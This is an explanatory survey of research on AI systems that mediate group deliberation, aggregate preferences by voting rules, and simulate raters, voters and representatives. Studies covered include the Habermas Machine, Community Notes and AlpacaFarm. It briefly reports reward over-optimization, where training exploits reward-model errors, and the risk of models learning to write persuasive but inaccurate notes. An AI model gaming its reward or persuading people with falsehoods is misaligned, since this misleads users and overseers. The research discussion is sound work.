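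The researchers also compared the system's statements with the opinions that members had written. People preferred their favourite of three machine-written statements to their favourite of the other members' opinions 65% of the time, and 59.5% of the time on topics absent from the training data. However, the members had written to express their own views, not to find common ground, so this comparison doesn't show how the system would perform against a human mediator.

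People might also agree with a statement just because it is sensible and vague, even if it was written for a different group. To test for this, the researchers silently withheld one or two members' opinions from the system. Those members rated their agreement 0.47 points lower on the seven-point scale than members whose opinions were included, though their quality ratings hardly differed. The statements therefore depend on the opinions of the particular group, but the small gap suggests that much of their appeal is more general.

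### A simulated election

DeepMind's next version is called the Habermas Machine, after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. The system still generates 16 candidates and uses a reward model to score them for each member, based on that member's opinion. It then turns the scores into a predicted ranking for each member and combines the rankings with a voting rule called the Schulze method, which replaces the social welfare function.

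Only the order within each member's ranking matters, so adding 10 to all of someone's scores has no effect, and the system no longer has to compare one person's 5 with another's. But it ignores how strongly each member prefers one statement to another. If three members score one statement 7, 7 and 2 and another 5, 5 and 5, the first wins because two of them prefer it, however much the third dislikes it.

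The Schulze method starts by finding which option in each pair a majority prefers. If one option, called the Condorcet winner, beats all the others, the method chooses it. For the ten residents that option is A, but an ordinary reward model would put B first.

Sometimes no option beats all the others. Suppose seven residents rank three statements about the high street. "Close" proposes closing it to cars, "Weekends" closing it only at weekends, and "Trial" a six-month experiment. Three residents rank them Close, Weekends, Trial. Two rank them Weekends, Trial, Close, and two rank them Trial, Close, Weekends. Close then beats Weekends by 5 to 2, Weekends beats Trial by 5 to 2, and Trial beats Close by 4 to 3, so whichever statement the group picks, a majority would prefer another.

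To break the cycle, the method also counts indirect victories. Weekends loses to Close directly, but it beats Trial, which beats Close. This chain of victories is a path from Weekends to Close, and its strength is the size of its smallest majority, here 4. For each pair of statements, the method compares the strongest path in one direction with the strongest path back:

| Pair | Strongest path from first to second | Strongest path back |
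|---|---|---|
| Close and Weekends | Close → Weekends: 5 | Weekends → Trial → Close: 4 |
| Close and Trial | Close → Weekends → Trial: 5 | Trial → Close: 4 |
| Weekends and Trial | Weekends → Trial: 5 | Trial → Close → Weekends: 4 |

Close wins because it has the stronger path against both rivals. In effect, the method sets aside the narrowest of the three majorities, the 4 to 3 vote for Trial over Close.

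Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method for a property called independence of clones, which stops near-identical options from affecting one another's chances. This matters when one language model writes all 16 candidates, because some will probably be close copies. In the example of the ten residents, everyone ranked C directly below B, where they would have put a slightly worse copy of B. Adding C made B overtake A under the Borda rule, which lacks this property. Under the Schulze method, A wins with or without C.

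### Adding critiques

The predicted rankings determine only which statements the group sees. In the main experiments, the system repeated its simulated election several times, and the members ranked the winners themselves. The Schulze method then used these rankings to pick one statement.

Next, each member privately wrote a critique of that statement. The generator read the critiques together with the original opinions and wrote new candidates, which went through the same simulated and real elections. Finally, the members chose between the first winner and the revised one. One question took about 15 minutes. (The members wrote their own critiques, though researchers have also trained "digital representatives" to write them on a member's behalf.)

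Members preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time across three sets of groups. They might have favoured it only because they had put work into it, so the researchers recruited new groups to test this. Everyone in these groups wrote critiques, then ranked statements from two versions of the system, only one of which used the critiques. They ranked that version's statements higher.

The study also compared the machine with human mediators. In each of 75 groups of six, one randomly chosen member read the others' opinions and wrote a group statement. These mediators had some training and were promised a generous bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44% of the time, a smaller lead than in the earlier, easier test against members' opinions. The machine's statements were about 20% longer,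 but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The mediators were amateurs, and the test compared only first drafts, because neither side received critiques.

### Changes of mind and the minority's share

People's own positions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement within a group as the gap between the shares on each side of a question, so a group split 80% to 20% scores 60 points. After using the Habermas Machine, groups scored about eight points higher on average. In the first set of groups, the share of groups in unanimous agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In another 75 groups, members read and rated one another's opinions without any mediation, and their agreement did not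 change.

That comparison suggests that the mediation, rather than just hearing from others, brought people together. It does not show that the mediator had to be a machine. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found a similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won. However, participants said their view had stayed the same in 60.3% of rounds.

A method that rewards agreement could achieve it by ignoring the minority. To check for this, the researchers used a language model to place each opinion and statement on a scale from disagreement to agreement with the proposal. They used these positions to estimate how much weight the statements gave to the minority's opinions. If the majority's average position is 0 and the minority's is 1, a statement at 0.5 gives both sides equal weight. On average, the minority made up 29% of the group. The first statements gave its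 opinions a weight of 0.29, in proportion to its size, and the revised statements gave them 0.36.

The extra weight probably came from the critiques, because the Schulze method does not favour minorities. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appealed to the majority, which prompted critical comments from the minority, and that the generator then moved the statement towards the minority. However, the measure describes only the position of a text. People who changed their minds moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

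The last experiment was an online citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that runs such assemblies, recruited 200 people by lottery to match the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups. Endorsement was about as high as in the earlier experiments, and agreement within groups rose again.

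Because every group discussed the same nine questions, the researchers could check whether opinions in separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. The evidence was weaker for the minimum wage, net-zero emissions and national pride, and opinions on Brexit did not move. The machine's own slant could have caused these shifts, but groups that saw more statements on one side were not significantly more likely to move that way. The assembly had no expert witnesses or fact-finding stage, which real assemblies normally have. *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, by Palomo Hernández, uses the norms built into the machine's design to examine whether its outputs deserve any democratic authority.

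### Which parts of the design are necessary?

The two DeepMind studies share several authors and use the same family of language models, so neither independently confirms the other. Later researchers have mostly examined individual parts of the design or proposed alternatives.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) reports no clear improvement in the Habermas Machine as the number of candidate statements rose from 1 to 50, although a working simulated election should find a better winner among more drafts. A simpler method that generated several drafts and kept the best one scored better throughout. However, the drafts came from Gemma 2, a small general-purpose model, rather than DeepMind's specially trained generator, and the scores measured how well language models could predict each statement, with no human readers involved. The test gives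 reason to doubt that more candidates always help, but it does not overturn the 40.8% against 31.9% that Bakker and colleagues found with real groups.

The voting rule is also open to question, because the 16 drafts are a tiny sample of the statements a language model could write. A statement may beat the other 15 even though a large coalition would prefer one that isn't among the drafts. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) studies what a voting rule inside the Habermas Machine should guarantee in this situation.

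*Generative Social Choice* (2025) finds subgroups with similar views and uses a language model to write a statement for each, rather than one statement for everyone. The prompt specifies "a single, clear stance" and rules out listing several viewpoints. The resulting slate of distinct positions avoids a bland compromise but leaves the full group without a common text.

It is also unclear how much special training current language models need. Tessler and colleagues found that their trained version of Chinchilla, a 2022 model, did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that they only prompted. But both models are now well behind the best available ones.

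### Approval from people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, must satisfy a much larger group. Users propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Under a rule called bridging, X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.

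Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at its core, which predicts the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$:

$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

The term $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is how generously this user rates compared with others. The algorithm learns the viewpoint factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ from past ratings. Their product is positive when the note suits the user's viewpoint and negative when it does not. The term $i_n$ is the note's appeal after allowing for viewpoint, and X uses it as the note's helpfulness score.

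Suppose three-quarters of the raters lean left, with $f_u = -1$, and a quarter lean right, with $f_u = 1$. Let $\mu + i_u$ be 0.25 for everyone, and count "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0:

| | Average rating from the left | Average rating from the right | Average from all raters | Viewpoint factor $f_n$ | Helpfulness score $i_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.25 |
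| Broad note | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.45 |

The two notes have the same average rating, but the broad note has a much higher score. Having more raters on the left does not help the partisan note, because the formula attributes its popularity among them to their viewpoint. The real algorithm also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings. For the three group members from earlier, bridging would choose the statement rated 5, 5, 5 over the one rated 7, 7, 2 if the two members who gave the 7s usually sided together against the third. Averaging the two camps' mean ratings would give 5 for the chosen statement and 4.5 for the other.

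Li and colleagues propose using this score to train a language model, and call the idea reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). A reward model would predict how various types of user would rate a draft note. The system would calculate the note's expected $i_n$ from these predictions and use it as the reward when training the language model. In the systems from DeepMind, predicted approval only selects among finished drafts. Here it would change the writer. (*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, a 2026 paper, uses the same name for a method that learns from citation signals and has nothing to do with bridging.)

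The proposal did not include an experiment. Li and colleagues warn that it could go wrong in two ways. The language model might learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, since raters can approve of a false statement. It might also settle on an "optimally inoffensive" style, a complaint critics also make about the Borda rule. To counter this, they suggest also rewarding notes that try new styles or approaches.

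De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) had already tested the scoring half of the idea in *Supernotes*. They trained a neural network on 2.1 million real ratings to predict how a given user would rate a given note. For each of 100 posts, a language model combined the existing notes into 100 candidates. The network predicted how a randomly drawn jury of users would rate each candidate, and the bridging formula turned those predictions into a score. Forty-two participants, split evenly between left and right, preferred the highest-scoring candidate to the best existing note 75.2% of the time.

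Much of that margin came from combining several notes into one. Other participants preferred the winner to a randomly chosen candidate 61.5% of the time, which is the better estimate of what the simulated jury added. The posts also suited the method, because the researchers used only those on which no existing note had yet won approval and their own model scored the new note above the best existing one.

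### AI-written notes on X

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose notes, while human raters still decide which ones appear. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran one of these systems for three months. It searched for evidence and wrote notes using prompted models. Only its final filter, which X supplied, was trained on the community's ratings. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated its 1,614 notes higher, on average, than human notes on the same posts.

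Even so, only 13.07% of its notes reached the status needed for public display, compared with 18.02% of human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this to timing. Their system could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, and having fewer ratings lowers a note's score. Among raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones (0.21 against 0.18). Good prompting can therefore earn approval across political divides without RLCF, and any benefit from RLCF would have to go beyond what prompting already achieves.

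*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter et al., 2026) describes X's own system, the Community Writer, which drafts notes with two versions of the Grok language model. One of them, CN Grok, has had "specialized post-training" on Community Notes data. Post-training covers many methods, so this description doesn't establish that CN Grok was trained with RLCF. Each version writes up to three drafts, and a small model trained on past ratings picks the best. This selection step is closer to the DeepMind systems. Filters then reject drafts that raters are unlikely to find helpful.

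In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 52% of the notes that raters approved for public display, while using 22% of the ratings. This shows that a system built around predicted approval can satisfy real raters on a large scale. These figures do not isolate the effect of training on raters' feedback, because the Community Writer also chooses which posts to address, works quickly, and deletes notes that are doing badly.

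In February 2026, X also introduced something like the Habermas Machine's critique round, called Collaborative Notes. Grok drafts a note, users rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, analysed all 19,146 versions written by early May. Revision generally made the notes more helpful, especially when a suggestion challenged the draft's main claim. Grok usually adopted factual corrections and additional context more readily than opinions about whether a post needed a note. Yet these notes were shown publicly less often than notes written by people or AI alone, mainly because too few users rated them. X's raters are volunteers, unlike DeepMind's participants, who were paid to read and rank every revision.

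## How can simulated people supply the preferences?

Collecting enough judgments from real people is slow and often expensive. Using a language model to simulate group members would remove that bottleneck, since a developer can run the model as often as the budget allows.

Simulations differ in how much of a person's part they take over. The reward model in the Habermas Machine only predicts how a member would rank finished statements, but a simulation can do more:

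| What the simulation produces | For the high street | How developers can use it |
|---|---|---|
| A label | Response A is better than response B | Training data for a reward model |
| A vote | This resident would back one plan over another | The reward itself, when a system trains to win votes |
| A written critique | The draft forgets about deliveries | Input for revising a group statement |
| A whole deliberation | Ten residents argue and reach a decision | An answer to a disputed question, or new training data |
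| An opinion | What this resident would tell someone who asked | Material for a chatbot's reply |

A simulated vote is easy to check against the vote of the person it simulates, but a simulated deliberation is much harder, because the same ten people might argue differently on another day.

### Virtual voters in an investment game

Before chatbots were common, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used simulated voters to train a system at DeepMind to share out money in a way that people would vote for. Participants played an investment game in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every player received some coins and chose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among the players. One player received 10 coins a round, and the other three each received 10 or fewer.

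Suppose the three poorer players receive 2 coins each and contribute both, while the richer player contributes 5 out of 10. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and three familiar rules would divide it as follows:

| Rule | Richer player | Each poorer player |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

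Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player puts in 5 coins and gets half of them back. In the real games, richer players contributed less under this rule when the others were poorer, which left less for everyone. Designing a popular rule therefore requires predicting how people will play as well as how they will vote.

Training a reinforcement-learning system directly on live players would have been far too slow and expensive, so Koster and colleagues first recorded people playing and trained neural networks to imitate them. These virtual players also voted between rules on the same principles as the real players. The system then adjusted its rule to win as many virtual votes as possible. New groups of people played under this rule and a rival one, then voted for which to use in a final, paid round. The researchers used the new data to improve the virtual players and repeated the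 process.

The final rule won 66.2% of real votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian one and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. It resembled the liberal egalitarian rule but returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. Under the most unequal conditions, it won 47.4% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was not reliably different from a tie. According to the preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), it also beat rules that human players had designed.

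To find out whether imitating people mattered, the researchers trained a second system on virtual players who maximised their own winnings. That system learned to pay mainly the three poorer players, who could outvote the richer one. When real people played, the richer player soon stopped contributing and everyone lost out. The system trained on imitations of people won 57.2% of the votes against the second system. When all four players started with the same number of coins, the two systems did about equally well.

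The game is much simpler than a conversation, since a move is a number of coins and a vote is a choice between two rules. The evidence is stronger because new people cast the final votes. Members of the same team warn in a later review, *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), that when simulated agents generate the data, the results are valid only to the extent that the model fits real behaviour.

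### Raters who are too consistent

The most direct use of simulation for language models is to replace the people who label pairs of responses. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *AlpacaFarm* to make research on RLHF cheaper. They prompted models such as GPT-4 to choose between two responses, which cost $6 per thousand labels, about a fiftieth of the price of human labels. Researchers would use the simulated labels to try out training methods, rather than to train a model for release, which is the best-known use of AI labels. They would then collect human labels only for the methods that worked.

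GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, almost as often as another human did (66%). But it was much more consistent than people. The researchers therefore built a pool of 13 simulated raters, using different models, prompt formats and examples. They also flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate people's inconsistency when they answer the same question twice.

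This extra disorder affected whether the simulation reproduced over-optimization, in which further training keeps raising the reward model's scores while the responses get worse. Dubois and colleagues trained models to increasingly high scores, using the same kind of rater to supply the labels and judge the results. With human raters, the models' win rate against a reference model rose at first and then fell. The same happened with the noisy pool, but with the single GPT-4 prompt the win rate never fell, so a developer using that prompt would conclude that training could safely continue much longer than it can. With that prompt, choosing the best of 1,024 responses also did far better than reinforcement learning, whereas with human raters reinforcement learning did better.

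Inconsistent labels probably cause over-optimization by making the reward model less accurate, which leaves more mistakes for the policy to exploit. To measure consistency, the researchers counted how often one label went against the majority of three others. This disagreement rate was 35% for people, 43% for the noisy pool and 10% for GPT-4. Over-optimization was strongest when the 13 raters and the random flips were combined, but the flips alone seemed to produce some of it.

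Random flips have a predictable effect on the group's choice. If a share $p$ of raters would prefer one response, flipping a quarter of the labels turns that share into

$$0.75\,p + 0.25\,(1-p) = 0.25 + 0.5\,p$$

The noise turns a 70% preference into 60%, and the gap in reward falls from 0.85 to 0.41. Each response's average win rate moves halfway towards 50%, so the Borda order does not change. For the ten residents who ranked three responses, win rates of 60%, 70% and 20% become 55%, 60% and 35%. Majority winners also stay the same. With enough labels, the noise would only shrink the gaps between scores. It is a bigger problem when there are few labels, because each one is now more likely to mislead the reward model.

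AlpacaFarm did well at its main task. Across eleven models, the ranking by simulated raters almost matched the ranking by people, with a correlation of 0.98 (on a scale where 1 means identical rankings). But a realistic simulation is not necessarily a good teacher. The researchers trained the same starting model by reinforcement learning on each kind of label and asked people to compare the results with an older OpenAI model:

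| Source of the training labels | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| Human raters | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| Noisy pool of 13 simulated raters | 43% |

Training on the noisy pool brought no improvement, while the unrealistically consistent GPT-4 labels produced roughly half the gain that human labels did. Dubois and colleagues conclude that researchers studying how training behaves need realistic variation, but that developers who want a better model should use one consistent rater. That advice suits questions on which most people want the same thing, but it would be poor advice for the high street, where one consistent rater would erase the disagreement the developer wants to represent.

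### From noise to personas

To represent a group, a developer would give each simulated rater a persona, such as the 58-year-old who owns a shoe shop on the high street. AlpacaFarm's 13 simulated raters do not represent 13 kinds of people, and its random preference flips are equally likely for every pair of responses.

Unlike random flips, disagreement among personas can follow a pattern, so the choice of voting rule matters again. If ten personas copy the ten residents, with six ranking A over B over C and four ranking B over C over A, the reward model puts B first even though a majority prefers A to each of the others. If one of the four switched to the majority's ranking, A's average win rate would rise to 70% and B's would fall to 65%, so the reward model would put A first. A language model that misrepresents one resident in ten could therefore change what the chatbot learns to write.

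If the developer records which persona cast each vote, the same data can also train a personalised reward model, and the developer can choose the voting rule later. This is easier with simulated people than with real ones, because every persona can judge every pair. Most human datasets have only one or a few votes per pair, too few to show which voters disagree with each other.

### Simulating a whole deliberation

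People often change their minds when they learn more or hear other views, but a label or vote from a persona leaves out that process. In *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, suggested simulating it. He based the idea on citizens' assemblies, whose members study a question and discuss it before they decide. A reasonably representative assembly costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. It could write general principles for a chatbot, but it could not judge each of the millions of responses those principles apply to.

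The proposal has four steps:

1. Collect questions on which informed, reasonable people disagree because they value different things, starting with difficult requests to chatbots.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to discuss these questions, with AI assistants to look up facts and suggest compromises, and record everything they say and decide.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given a description of that person's background.
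4. For a new question, run several copies of the model with different backgrounds, let them deliberate, and combine their conclusions into one answer.

The background would be a page or two in the participant's own words about their upbringing, politics, moral convictions and formative experiences. Leike considers demographic labels a poor substitute, because people of the same age, sex and region often disagree.

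Leike imagines a button beside each ChatGPT response that lets the user object to it. Pressing the button would start a simulated assembly on whether the response was appropriate, and the user could read the discussion or join it. If the assembly found the response inappropriate, the case could go to human reviewers and then into the training data. Leike estimates that a dollar would buy tens of hours of simulated discussion at 2023 prices.

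Leike lists three ways to combine the simulated members' conclusions. The members could argue until they reach a compromise, though one may not exist. They could hold an ordinary vote, which tends to override minorities with strong views. Or they could use quadratic voting, in which each member has a budget of credits and casting $n$ votes on a question takes $n^2$ credits. Suppose the seven residents who mildly prefer A use 1 credit each, while the three who strongly prefer B use 9 each. B wins by nine votes to seven. In real elections, people could buy and sell such votes, but a developer can prevent simulated members from trading. Leike recommends repeating each deliberation with other members and other voting methods to see whether the result changes.

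He also compares ways of judging the imitations. The usual training loss rewards a model for predicting a person's exact words, which matter less than the person's values. Participants could instead rate how well the model speaks for them. He argues that the best test is whether simulated assemblies reach the same decisions as real ones. This test is also the most expensive, since it requires holding real assemblies, and at least some of the simulated backgrounds must belong to real people who can be invited to deliberate.

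Leike did not build the system, and he acknowledges several weaknesses. Language models may fall back on stereotypes, and they were not good at simulating someone who learns about a subject and changes their mind. The few people recorded in step 2 would have far more influence than everyone else. No one would be accountable if an answer turned out badly. He presents the method as a cheap approximation for decisions that no assembly would have time to consider, and says that people should still make the important ones.

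### A representative who leaves the outcome unchanged

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) turns Leike's preferred test into a definition. A digital representative is a language model that takes a person's place in a group decision. They consider it good if the group reaches an outcome just as good for its members as the one they would have reached without it.

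An exact copy of the person, one that would say the same things with the same probabilities in every situation, would pass this test, but a representative can pass without being an exact copy. If a resident would have written "Don't forget the delivery vans" and the representative writes "Shops need access for deliveries", a mediator such as the Habermas Machine will probably revise the statement in the same way. Jarrett and colleagues prove that there are good representatives that are not copies whenever some features of what people say never affect the members' payoffs. Scoring an imperfect copy one remark at a time can overrate it, because small errors can build up over a discussion.

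They measure how far a set of representatives falls short by

$$\max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T},\; Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \;\mathcal{L}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\pi^*,\tau)}\,Q(\omega),\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\tilde\pi,\tau)}\,Q(\omega)\Big)$$

$\pi^*$ describes how the real members behave, and $\tilde\pi$ describes the group with one or more representatives in place. The decision procedure $\tau$ might be a vote or a mediator, and $f$ gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes $\omega$. $Q(\omega)$ lists how much each member values an outcome, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between two such lists. The best possible score is zero. Taking the maximum scores representatives on the procedure and the set of values for which they do worst.

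Taking the maximum matters because a bad representative can go unnoticed under a single procedure. Seven of the ten residents prefer A. If a representative replaces one of the other three and wrongly votes for A, the count goes from 7–3 to 8–2, but A still wins by majority. Judged by majority rule alone, the representative looks perfect. But under a rule that requires 80% support, A passes only because of the wrong vote.

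To test the idea, Jarrett and colleagues used records from the Habermas Machine study, with 1,662 discussions and 2,290 participants in groups of three to five. The representatives wrote only the critiques that members normally write before the mediator revises its draft statement. Each representative received the question, the member's opinion on it and the draft statement, plus the member's opinions and critiques on other questions.

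The researchers trained two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to predict the critiques people had written. They tested the models on 330 discussions whose participants and questions were not in the training data. Information about how a person had argued before helped the models much more than a demographic profile did. Adding the profile to the person's earlier opinions and critiques made almost no difference.

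One participant supported a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The trained 30-billion-parameter model generated a response that also agreed with the draft and warned against a tax severe enough to make people leave. The smaller trained model's response only expressed agreement and said that the draft captured "the nuances of the issue well". Without this training, the larger model generated a response that questioned whether the tax was needed at all.

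The main test replaced real critiques with simulated ones, let the mediator revise the statement, and compared the result with the revision based on the real critiques. A reward model predicted how much each replaced member would agree with each version. Predicted agreement fell significantly when untrained representatives replaced one member or the whole group, but little or not at all when the representatives were trained.

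A second comparison used PaLM 2, a much larger language model, as the judge. When a representative replaced one member, its judgments differed little between the trained and untrained models, and even the weakest model came within 13 percentage points of the result for real critiques. Jarrett and colleagues think the differences were small because the mediator tends to disregard critiques that stand out from the rest. Replacing one member is therefore a weak test, for the same reason that a wrong vote can go unnoticed. When representatives replaced everyone, the weakest model scored 30 points below the result for real critiques, and the trained 30-billion-parameter model did notably better than the others.

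These results support a claim narrower than the definition. The experiment used only one mediator, so it could not show which procedure the representatives do worst on. The representatives also had members' own written initial opinions, which contained most of the information they needed about the question. No participant read the new statements. A reward model from the same research project as the mediator estimated their approval, and the other judge was also a language model. Jarrett and colleagues name human validation and simulated opinions as the next steps. They intend the representatives for testing decision procedures cheaply, and say that real people must still evaluate the results.

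### Asking simulated people when a question arrives

Simulated preferences can also be used after training, when a user asks a question. Milli, Berker and colleagues (2026) propose this for questions about what people should do or think in *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*. They argue that the main danger with such questions is that a chatbot steers users towards its own conclusion instead of helping them form one. In simulation-augmented generation (SAGE), the chatbot picks a relevant population, such as the people of the user's country, though the user may be able to change this choice. It then asks simulated members of that population for their views, combines those views into a reply, and tells the user whom it consulted and how representative the reply is.

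A chatbot would take too long to answer if it consulted a simulation of every citizen. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) therefore reduces the number in two stages. First, the developer simulates a random sample of the population, perhaps 1,000 people. Then, for each question, a component called the router picks a few of them, perhaps ten, for the chatbot to consult.

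The router should pick responses so that large groups get their share of the places. If there are $k$ places, a group that makes up at least $\ell/k$ of the population has a claim to $\ell$ of them. If every member of the group would give the same unselected response a reward of at least $t$, then at least $\ell$ of the selected responses must each get a reward of at least $t$ from someone in the group. Otherwise, the members could reasonably complain that the router had passed over a response they all liked.

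An example adapted from the paper has six simulated residents and three places for their responses. Four residents want to close the high street to cars completely. One would close it only at weekends, and another would close it but let delivery vans through. Each of these two finds complete closure closer to their own view than the other's exception. K-means, a standard clustering method, would sort the responses into three clusters and pick one from each. This breaks the condition because the four who agree are two-thirds of the population and so have a claim to two of the three places, but k-means gives them one.

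The router that Kraiczy and colleagues propose works like a market. Each resident starts with one unit of money, and a place costs two units, which is the number of residents divided by the number of places. The router starts with a very high standard for what counts as supporting a response and gradually lowers it. Whenever a response's supporters together have enough money left, they pay for a place and the response gets it.

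The four who agree buy two places at once and have nothing left. The other two have one unit each and must pool them to buy the third place. As the standard falls, the first response they both support is another one for complete closure, so all three places go to the same view. This meets the condition, but so would two responses for complete closure and one for weekends. The condition sets a minimum for large groups and does not require variety, so a chatbot could receive a proportional set of responses that don't mention weekends or deliveries.

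The first stage, sampling, is surprisingly cheap. For a population of $n_H$ people, the theorem requires a sample of

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2\,k\,n_H}{\delta} \right\rceil$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, and $\varepsilon$ is the extra share of the population that a group needs before the guarantee covers it. With ten places, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.04$, about 9,000 simulated people are enough for a world of 8 billion, and about 6,200 for a city of a million. (The paper gives 9,000 for $\varepsilon = 0.03$, but its formula requires about 16,000 at that value.) A group would need 14% of the population instead of 10% to be guaranteed one place, and its guaranteed reward would also be lower than before.

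The second stage has to choose people before their simulations have responded, so a small model predicts where each simulated person's response would fall on a map of opinions. People tend to agree with responses close to their own on this map. The router uses the predictions to choose people, and the chatbot runs only their simulations.

Errors at this stage weaken the guarantee. The theory measures the distance between opinions as an angle and sets the reward equal to its cosine, so a perfect match is worth 1. Let $\alpha$ be the largest angle between what a person wants and their simulation's response, and $\eta$ the largest error in predicting that response. If a group's members all lie within an angle $\beta$ of an unselected response, the theorem guarantees the group only responses within $\beta + 2\alpha + 4\eta$ of some member. With $\beta = 20°$, $\alpha = 10°$ and $\eta = 5°$, that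 angle is 60°. The unselected response is then worth at least 0.94 to every member, but the guaranteed responses may be worth as little as 0.5 to the member they are closest to.

Kraiczy and colleagues tested the router on two sets of simulated people. One set imitated 310 Americans who had discussed the 2024 campus protests on Remesh, a platform for collecting opinions. The other imitated users of a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The router met the condition on more questions than k-means or random selection did, for every number of places from three to ten. All three methods did worse as the number of places grew, probably because smaller groups then had claims, and prediction errors affected those groups more.

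One of the Remesh questions asked whether pension fund managers should be allowed to consider ethics or politics when investing. About 80% of the simulated people leaned towards yes. With four places, a group must make up a quarter of the population to be entitled to one, so the people who said no were too few. Both k-means and random selection chose some of them anyway, which broke the condition by leaving the majority with too few places. A user who wants to know what people think might well prefer the set that includes the dissenters. With five places, a group would need only a fifth of the population, and the paper leaves the number of places to the developer.

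Because the researchers couldn't access real people's rewards, they treated each simulated response as exactly what the person wanted, which sets $\alpha$ to zero. The tests therefore measure how well a few simulations represent a larger set of simulations, not how well either represents the public. The tests also end before the chatbot writes anything, and Kraiczy and colleagues leave combining the responses to future work. They warn against using the router on its own. Even when given ten well-chosen opinions, a chatbot could still cover nine of them in a single sentence.

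## Do simulated groups decide as real groups do?

The router's tests compared simulated people with other simulations. Comparing them with the public is harder, partly because a simulation can match a real group in three ways. It can match individuals, with each simulated resident voting as the real one would; the spread of opinion, with the panel splitting in the same proportions as the town; or the group's decision.

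A simulation can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Here are three simulated panels that misrepresent the ten residents who split seven to three over the high street:

| Panel | Residents' votes it gets right | Split between A and B | Majority decision | A's lead in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real residents | – | 7–3 | A | 0.85 |
| Everyone votes for A | 7 | 10–0 | A | No limit |
| Three supporters of A swap votes with the three supporters of B | 4 | 7–3 | A | 0.85 |
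| Three supporters of A vote for B | 7 | 4–6 | B | −0.41 |

The unanimous panel and the panel that chooses B predict individuals' votes equally well, but only one reaches the right decision. The panel with swapped votes predicts individuals' votes least accurately, yet it gives an ordinary reward model the correct vote margin, because that model's training data doesn't show who cast which vote.

### Individual raters

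In *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues compared simulated raters with the people they imitated. They went back to 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot responses two years earlier. Each person talked to four chatbots built on Llama, Meta's open model, and ranked them. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, then repeated the experiment, playing each participant based on a profile.

The simulated raters ranked the four chatbots in broadly the same order as the people did. On individual judgments, they matched the people they played much less often than those people matched themselves. The rankings can still be similar because each averages over thousands of judgments, so many mistakes cancel out.

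One of those mistakes was a strong preference for whichever chatbot came first. The order was random, so the chatbot in each position should have been ranked best 25% of the time. People ranked the last chatbot best 28.6% of the time. The simulated raters that held their own conversations ranked the first chatbot best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2%.

Simulated users were also far more alike than real ones. They tended to raise familiar policy debates such as remote work and universal basic income, while only real people raised some subjects, including abortion and Israel–Palestine. A developer who lets simulated people write the prompts as well as judge the responses may therefore get few prompts about the questions that divide people most. Kirk and colleagues point out that they tested a common but simple method, and that newer simulators may do better.

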